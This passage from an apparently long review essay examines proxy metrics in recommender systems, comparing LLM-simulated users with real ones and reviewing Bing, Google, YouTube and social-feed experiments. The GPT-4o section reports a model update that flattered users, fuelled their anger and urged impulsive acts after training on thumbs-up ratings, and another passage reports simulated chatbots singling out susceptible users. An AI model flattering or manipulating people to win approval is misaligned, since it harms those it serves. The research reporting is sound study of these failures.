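When the outcome is measured can matter as much. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners using Amazon purchase records and Last.fm listening records. They varied how often users took a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves (the adoption rate). At the end of the simulation, users with higher adoption rates could appear to have more varied consumption, but at any fixed adoption rate, each user's consumption became less varied over time.

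A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose users with a low adoption rate begin with 10 kinds of product and end with 6, while users with a high rate begin with 13 and end with 8. A researcher who looks only at the end will conclude that recommendations add variety, since 8 is more than 6, but one who follows either group from the start will see it lose about two-fifths of its variety.

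### Language models in the role of users

Users like these follow rules that anyone can inspect. Many researchers now simulate users with language models instead, as *Moloch's Bargain* did with the personas that judged its sales pitches and campaign statements. A language model can react to what a message says, but nobody writes down its rules of behaviour, so researchers have to compare its reactions with those of real people.

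Zhou, Sun and colleagues made the largest such comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). They used 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order, with GPT-5.2 as the service agent. They had 451 people play the customer, three for each task, and had 31 language-model simulators play the same role in the same tasks. The table compares the people with one of the simulators.

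| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once, whereas a person might begin by saying only that they needed help with a return. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulators politely tried another approach. This made the agent's work easier, and it completed up to 77.8% of tasks with simulators, compared with 63.6% with people. Four models specially trained to imitate users produced lower success rates than people did, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

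The simulators also tended to give higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher by 55% of the scale's length, and the conversation overall by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded.

Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100 of how closely simulated users match real ones. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, except among OpenAI's models. In a small test, instructing a simulator to behave more like the people in the study made some features more human but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

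The comparison is also limited by its human participants, who were playing customers with no money or flight of their own at stake and were mostly English speakers in the United States. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the retail tasks in *Lost in Simulation*. The simulators matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well. The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones, so researchers cannot correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount.

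An agreeable simulated user could bias research on specification gaming in either direction. It may reward deception that real users would punish, or accept harm that they would complain about.

Simulated users can also hide the gap between engagement and satisfaction. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies two simulators, Agent4Rec and SimUSER, in which a language model browses pages of recommended films or CDs. The model's instructions describe the user's tastes and, separately, how active the user is, which should affect only how long the user browses. The researchers switched low-activity users to high activity without changing their tastes. They also varied how much of the list came from the recommender's top choices, filling the rest with its lowest-ranked items. The table shows Agent4Rec's results for films.

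| Top choices in the list | Activity | Pages viewed | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Low | 1.00 | 3.18 |
| Half | High | 3.10 | 7.44 |
| One in ten | Low | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| One in ten | High | 3.89 | 6.51 |

Filling the list with poor suggestions lowered satisfaction by less than one point, while telling the simulated user to be active raised it by more than three. An active user with a bad list seemed twice as satisfied as an inactive user with a much better one. The active users also accepted more items that did not fit their tastes, apparently because accepting items justified further browsing. By contrast, among the real people in the film and CD records behind the simulation, more active users gave lower ratings on average, though the relationship was very weak for CDs.

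An engineer using this simulator to look for a harmful feed could easily miss one, because the simulator would classify users as satisfied even if they scrolled for hours through things they disliked. Such scrolling is a standard example of engagement without benefit.

Kim and colleagues propose a fix that compares each page with the categories the person has favoured in the past. The simulator labels the page as above, near or below the person's usual standard, and the session ends after two consecutive pages below it, whatever the activity setting. This reduced the inflation, but it also reintroduces hand-written rules of behaviour, which language models were supposed to make unnecessary.

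Language models also vary less than people do, which *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls the "average persona" problem. In one game, two players each name a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points, plus 20 more for naming exactly one less than the other. Anthis, Liu and colleagues report in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) that language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. This lack of variety is a serious weakness when harm falls on a minority, because a population of average personas might contain none of the susceptible users whom Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to single out.

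### Realism and robustness

Larooij and Törnberg examined how researchers checked their results in 35 studies that simulated societies with language-model agents. In 22 of the studies, the only main check was subjective, such as whether the agents seemed believable to the researchers, to paid raters or to another language model. Fifteen of those 22 used no other kind of check. Most of the 35 studies ran their simulation only once, although language models give different answers each time.

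Many of the objective checks tested the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg judge models by operational validity, meaning that a model must be accurate enough for its intended purpose. Researchers who simulate social media usually want to know how a ranking algorithm affects people, yet many check whether simulated posts read like real ones. That similarity is nearly irrelevant unless the algorithm ranks posts by their style. They would need to show that agents react to posts when real users would.

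How well a model imitates real users' writing varies with the setting. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) trained a small model to write replies in the style of particular users of X, formerly Twitter. They compared its replies with the real ones using BLEU, a measure of overlapping phrases that runs from 0 to 1. Training raised the score from 0.019 to 0.239 in English, but only from 0.005 to 0.021 in German, where the model had far fewer replies to learn from. They recommend that researchers publish such a measure of realism with every simulated finding, as a guide to how far to trust it.

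A simulation can also seem realistic yet depend on a detail that nobody thought important. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of language-model agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Every agent received the same description of its character, a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, and only the layout varied. GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph of prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a researcher who used only DeepSeek-V3.2 would have concluded that layout doesn't matter.

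Changing how the agents saw the history of the game, by contrast, made little difference. In a simulated social network of 100 agents, a longer feed slightly increased the agents' tendency to keep to their own side, but the length of their memory had no significant effect on it. Since researchers cannot tell in advance which details matter, Ye and colleagues want them to vary the details and report what changes. They would require little such testing from researchers looking for hypotheses, more from those who claim to have found a mechanism, and the most from those advising on policy.

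Ye and colleagues respond to the complaint that such audits cost too much by suggesting that researchers test the details most likely to affect their claim. They accept that even robust results from language models are weaker evidence than results from people. A simulation can give the same wrong answer under every layout and with every model, for example if all the models are too polite.

### Experiments that nobody could run on people

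Researchers still use simulated users because some questions are hard to study any other way. An ethics committee would probably not let researchers assign people to a feed designed to make them extremists, and no one can run the same society twice with different ranking algorithms. Despite their criticism, Winecoff and colleagues note that simulations pose no ethical risk to participants. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) adds that researchers can make two simulations differ in a single feature, while real platforms differ in too many ways at once to isolate one cause.

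Anthis and colleagues argue that critics underestimate how accurate language-model simulations of people can become. In the largest test they cite, GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. The adjusted correlation between its predictions and the actual effects was 91%, compared with 84% for lay people's predictions. In another test, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to a language model, which predicted that person's survey answers 85% as accurately as the person reproduced them two weeks later. Anthis and colleagues think simulations are already good enough for pilot studies and exploration, where a false lead does little harm.

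Both successes involve short surveys or experiments of a familiar kind. A person's answers to a questionnaire may reveal little about how a year of recommendations would affect them. Simulations are most useful where no human data exist, but researchers cannot check them there. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) notes that studies of new or unobservable social processes often have no human baseline.

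A partial solution is to check the parts of a simulation that people can safely test. Anthis and colleagues suggest doing this for a large simulated society. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare many systems, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the systems rank the same.

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, used 13,835 simulated users of X to test how a platform could get people to engage with reliable news. In an unmodified feed of 40 posts, news received 1.1% of the agents' likes, comments, reposts and follows. Adding two news posts raised this share to 7.6%, and adding four raised it to 12.0%. Putting two at or near the top of the feed raised it to 40.8%.

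An earlier experiment with people also added news to their feeds. It measured how much news they watched rather than what they liked or shared, but the effect went in the same direction and was similar in size relative to the amount of news added. Moving news to the top of the feed had by far the largest simulated effect, but Li and colleagues had no experiment with people to compare it with. Each agent received all 40 posts in a single prompt, so it may have favoured the first few for reasons unrelated to why a person stops scrolling.

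## Proxy failures measured in deployed systems

Companies that run search engines, feeds and chatbots can test their proxies on real users, usually with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a product and compare how they behave. A company can detect a bad proxy this way only if it also measures something closer to the goal, such as how often users come back or what they say they want.

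### A bug that raised revenue

A bug in a test on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once gave users very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so on these measures the bug looked like a great success. Users searched again because the first results had not helped, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were more relevant by comparison.

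Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If a bug raises queries per session to 2.3 and annoyed users cut back to 9.6 sessions, the total rises about 10%, to 22,080, even though people need more searches to find an answer and use the service less often. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging tests, on the assumption that satisfied users return more often. Fewer queries per session are better, as long as people still complete their tasks.

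The bug arose by accident, not from an optimiser's search, but a company that automatically kept whichever version earned more would have kept it. Kohavi and colleagues compare its effect to that of a shop raising its prices, which earns more at first but loses customers later. They did not measure how many users Bing would eventually have lost.

Their paper also describes a measurement fault. Microsoft added code that ran whenever a user clicked on a search result, which slowed the page slightly, yet the test showed more clicks. Some clicks are lost because the browser loads the next page before recording them, and a delay gives it more time to do so. Recorded clicks can therefore rise even when users click no more than before.

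### Learning to ignore ads

Google's search-ads team measured the kind of delayed harm that Kohavi and colleagues had to assume. Showing more ads raises revenue at once, but users who see many poor ads may learn to ignore them, which the team calls ads blindness. A test of a few days ends before this happens, and seasonal changes and other updates can easily hide it in a test that runs for months.

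Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, isolated what users learn from ads by showing both groups the same ads for a period after the test. Any remaining difference must come from what users learned earlier. Suppose one group sees 100 ads and clicks on 5% of them, while another sees 150 and at first clicks on 4%. The second group makes 6 clicks to the first group's 5, so the extra ads appear to bring in 20% more clicks. After three months, the second group's click rate has fallen to 3% and it makes only 4.5 clicks. When both groups then see 100 ads, the first makes 5 clicks and the second 3.75.

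The team also tracked the change as it happened. Each day it showed the new version to a new random group of users who normally saw the old one, and compared them with users who had seen the new version for months. Both groups saw the same ads that day, so only their past experience differed.

In ten such studies of changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click gradually moved to a new level. Whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads they had seen. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) defines ad quality by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it leads to. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for these effects. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the team says benefited both users and the business.

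Google's experiments are some of the best evidence of divergence in a deployed system, because the team used random assignment, repeated the result across many changes and persuaded the company to give up short-term revenue. But the measure closer to the true goal was long-term clicking on ads, so the studies show that the proxy failed the company's goal, and only indirectly that it harmed users. Heavy advertising also does not drive people away on every platform. In an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) found that hiding 82% of ads raised time on the platform by only 6%. Replacing targeted ads with untargeted ones reduced long-run engagement, which fits Google's finding that the quality of ads matters.

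The simulated choice between chocolate and kale has the same structure as Google's problem, but it appeared in 2019, four years after Google published its results, so it did not predict them.

### From views to watch time

In 2012 YouTube changed its recommendations to favour videos that would increase a viewer's total watch time instead of the number of views. *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, the company's announcement, said that the old system had rewarded videos that attracted clicks over those that kept people watching. *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a later company history, gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights, who clicks on several videos of people talking about the match in a bedroom, each click a success by the old measure, before finding the footage.

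YouTube reported that views fell by 20% immediately after the switch, while watch time rose. Business Insider reports that the number of visitors held steady, so the fall in views did not come from people leaving the site.

Watch time is also an imperfect proxy for how much viewers value a video. YouTube's account of its history gives the example of staying up late to watch random videos instead of learning a language. The company therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few viewers respond, so YouTube trains a model to predict the missing ratings and tests it on responses held out of training. Even perfect predictions would not be enough to decide what to recommend, because some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, which the company does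 not want to promote.

Creators also adapted to the new measure, some by shortening their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, and others by lengthening them to accumulate more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this might not help, because it was optimising the whole viewing session. Similar concerns arose again in August 2026, when YouTube began including people who leave a video immediately in its public view counts. The Next Web's *YouTube view counts will rise on 24 August* quotes a creator's argument that this reduces the downside of clickbait.

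The 20% fall shows that ranking by views and ranking by watch time favoured different videos. YouTube gives no survey results from before and after the switch, so the fall does not show how much better off viewers were. YouTube's figures also include a case where the proxy and the goal agreed. When the company demoted salacious and tabloid videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. The recommender had been showing these videos even though they slightly reduced the watch time it was meant to increase.

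### Thumbs up for flattery

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

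OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations measured flattery. The company trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it used much the same information as the reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used the product. A person who enjoys flattery will reward it both in training and in the test. The testers' judgement was closer to the goal, but it was informal and came from only a few people. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too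 much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI published no measure of how much more the model flattered users or how many people it harmed. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, so the exact contribution of the thumbs-up reward is unknown.

The GPT-4o case is the only one of these four company cases with a close simulated precedent. In a 2024 experiment with simulated users, Williams and colleagues showed that user approval could be a dangerous reward. The chatbots in that experiment singled out susceptible users, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-4o did.

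### Three claims about social feeds

Critics of social media often claim together that users dislike what they click on, that this content changes them, and that society suffers as a result. These claims need different evidence. Someone can resent an angry thread and forget it by evening, or enjoy a feed that is making them more hostile to their neighbours. A feed can also harm society without changing the average reader, for instance if politicians learn from it to post insults.

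### What users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested the first claim on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. At the time, Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets, in random order.

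The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed, all topics | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, politics only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |

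Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking chose, but they liked its political tweets slightly less than those in the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, users would rate a political tweet chosen by the ranking lower than one from the chronological feed about 55% of the time. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so for political tweets the proxy conflicted with users' stated preferences.

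Designers of simulated feeds usually build in a gap between engagement and value. Milli and colleagues measured this gap on Twitter and found it small for political tweets and slightly reversed for tweets overall. Their sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and the data cover only one moment, so the data do not show how people would rate a feed after years of use.

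What users say they want is also an imperfect measure of the goal. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of roughly 20, that each person said they most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the user's opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

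A more recent study suggests that unwelcome posts remained common on X. Researchers from Stanford and elsewhere collected the feeds of 715 American users and surveyed their values. IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026) reports that recommended posts tended to conflict with users' own values and that such posts drew more replies. The researchers think the algorithm learns from these rare but strong reactions and shows more similar posts. The effect was uneven, according to the headline of Bonk's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026). Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the company cut recommendations of such posts to about a tenth of their earlier level after the study appeared.

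Hostile content seems to raise engagement on some platforms. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Mateusz Stalinski and his co-authors describe a browser extension that hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on those sites, saw fewer ads, and spent more time on other social media. A separate survey experiment indicated that toxic posts arouse curiosity. People may click out of curiosity without wanting more such posts, but they may also value satisfying that curiosity. The drop in time spent does not distinguish between these two possibilities.

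Opinion about feeds as a whole is divided. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer a chronological feed and 26% an algorithmic one, but among the heaviest users 38% prefer chronological and 44% algorithmic. The field evidence therefore supports a narrow version of the first claim, that engagement ranking picks political posts that users like somewhat less than the alternative, but does not show that people dislike most of what they click on.

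### Whether feeds change their users

Simulated recommenders changed their users' tastes in general, while most field experiments have looked specifically for changes in affective polarisation, which is dislike of the opposing party relative to one's own. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate both parties from 0 to 100 and taking the difference.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises the largest early experiments, which researchers ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. The researchers gave some users chronological feeds, and in other experiments reduced reshared posts, posts from like-minded sources or political advertising. None of these changes detectably affected polarisation or a range of other political attitudes.

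Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election to limit the spread of unreliable news. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* that the ordinary algorithmic feed had therefore carried less of this news than usual during the experiment, which would make it look less harmful than it normally was. The random assignment is still valid, but the result applies only to the feed that Meta ran in those months. Participants had also already used the algorithmic feed for years. As Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out, turning the algorithm off cannot show whether it had shaped their views earlier.

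Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) addressed this second problem in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Some had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the experiment measured the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

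Turning the algorithm on increased engagement and moved opinions to the right. Users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Turning it off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users who switched back to the chronological feed kept seeing their posts.

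This result makes the null findings from 2020 less reassuring, because an algorithm can have effects that persist after someone turns it off. However, the result comes from a different platform and from one period in that platform's history. The algorithm changed opinions about current issues, but not party loyalty or affective polarisation. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted.

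Other researchers have changed which posts appear instead of choosing between a company's existing feeds. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), later published in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension showed users more or fewer of them for about a week.

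Stray and colleagues extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X. They tested five alternative rankings with 9,386 participants for up to six months around the 2024 election. One promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, another did the same while demoting insults and outrage, and a third inserted news from reliable sources with varied politics. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties, and the fifth replaced them with ones that both sides were likely to value.

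| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Chronological order | Up to three months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile political posts | About a week | Fell by 2.1 points |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm turned on or off | Seven weeks | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Up to six months | Fell by 1.5 points |

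A change of 1.5 points on this 100-point scale is small, but polarisation in the United States has been rising by about 0.6 points a year, so the change equals about two and a half years of that rise. The effect on Stray and colleagues' main index, which also includes friendships across party lines, was only 0.027 standard deviations. Agent-based simulations had suggested that different rankings could reduce polarisation, and the field results agree on the direction.

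Stray and colleagues' other results show why the claims about feeds should be kept separate. Although polarisation fell, participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from the rankings that inserted news and challenged stereotypes, even though the news ranking also produced one of the largest reductions in polarisation. Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. Outsiders with a browser extension thus increased time on X while making its users a little less polarised, although companies are often assumed to have already pushed engagement as high as it will go.

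These experiments have important gaps. The extension worked only on desktop computers, whereas most people use social media on their phones. Of the 16,823 people who answered the first survey, 3,739 answered the last, although the researchers found no sign that this biased the comparison. Shorter experiments have given mixed results. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports that finding from three studies in which participants used a recommender resembling YouTube's. By contrast, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested a mathematical model's prediction in a controlled experiment and found that personalised, engagement-based ranking increased polarisation and extreme choices.

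A browser extension also leaves the company's recommender in place, and the recommender may adapt to it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a video platform that altered at most one in 400 recommendations. During the week of the intervention, total use rose by about 2% and nighttime use by nearly 15%, and engagement remained higher for several weeks. The effect was large partly because the recommender adapted to the intervention. A simulation with a fixed recommender would miss this adaptation, as would an experiment that ended after a day.

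*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), which can be compared directly with the experiment on X, simulated a switch to a chronological feed and found that engagement fell on average and spread more evenly across the accounts users already followed. In the X experiment, turning the algorithm on raised engagement, but turning it off did not produce a comparable change. Gauthier and colleagues explain this asymmetry by users bringing newly followed activists with them into the chronological feed. This cannot happen in the simulation, where the chronological feed shows users only accounts they have shared before.

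Field evidence therefore gives good support to a modest version of the second claim. Randomized experiments show that changing a feed can change people's opinions and their feelings about opponents, though usually only slightly and not on every platform. None of these experiments shows that a recommender chose posts because of how they would change someone, as the simulated recommenders learned to do.

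### Harm to society

An experiment that assigns individuals to different feeds cannot measure everything a feed does to a society, because people who post also learn which posts succeed. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking gradually changes the information available to everyone, and that studies of individuals' beliefs miss this change.

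Suppose 10 of every 100 posts people see are hostile, and a company tests a new ranking on a small share of its users. Those users see 12 hostile posts per 100, while everyone else still sees 10. The company then adopts the ranking for all users. Politicians and other frequent posters notice that hostile posts now reach more people and write more of them, until 20 of every 100 posts people see are hostile. The test accurately measured the ranking's initial effect but detected only a fifth of the eventual increase. It would also have missed most of an improvement that spread in the same way.

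Field evidence supports parts of this process. When Stalinski and his co-authors hid toxic posts from users, those users' own posts became less toxic. YouTube creators changed the length of their videos to suit what they believed the ranking rewarded. Stray and colleagues predict that their rankings would reduce polarisation more than they measured if a platform adopted them for everyone, because people would share different posts and creators would have different incentives. Their design could not test this prediction.

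Even a well-measured rise in polarisation would not by itself show harm. Stray and colleagues note that disagreement is a normal part of democracy and that researchers dispute whether dislike of the other party leads people to support political violence or undemocratic behaviour. In their experiment, polarisation fell but support for partisan violence did not change detectably. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

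The third claim has the weakest field support, mainly because the available experiments test it poorly. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) review 144 articles and explain that controlled experiments normally assume that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else, which is rarely true on a social network. Assigning whole communities to different rankings would capture more of the effect. Companies routinely run experiments on their recommenders and could do this, but outside researchers have only restricted access to the results.
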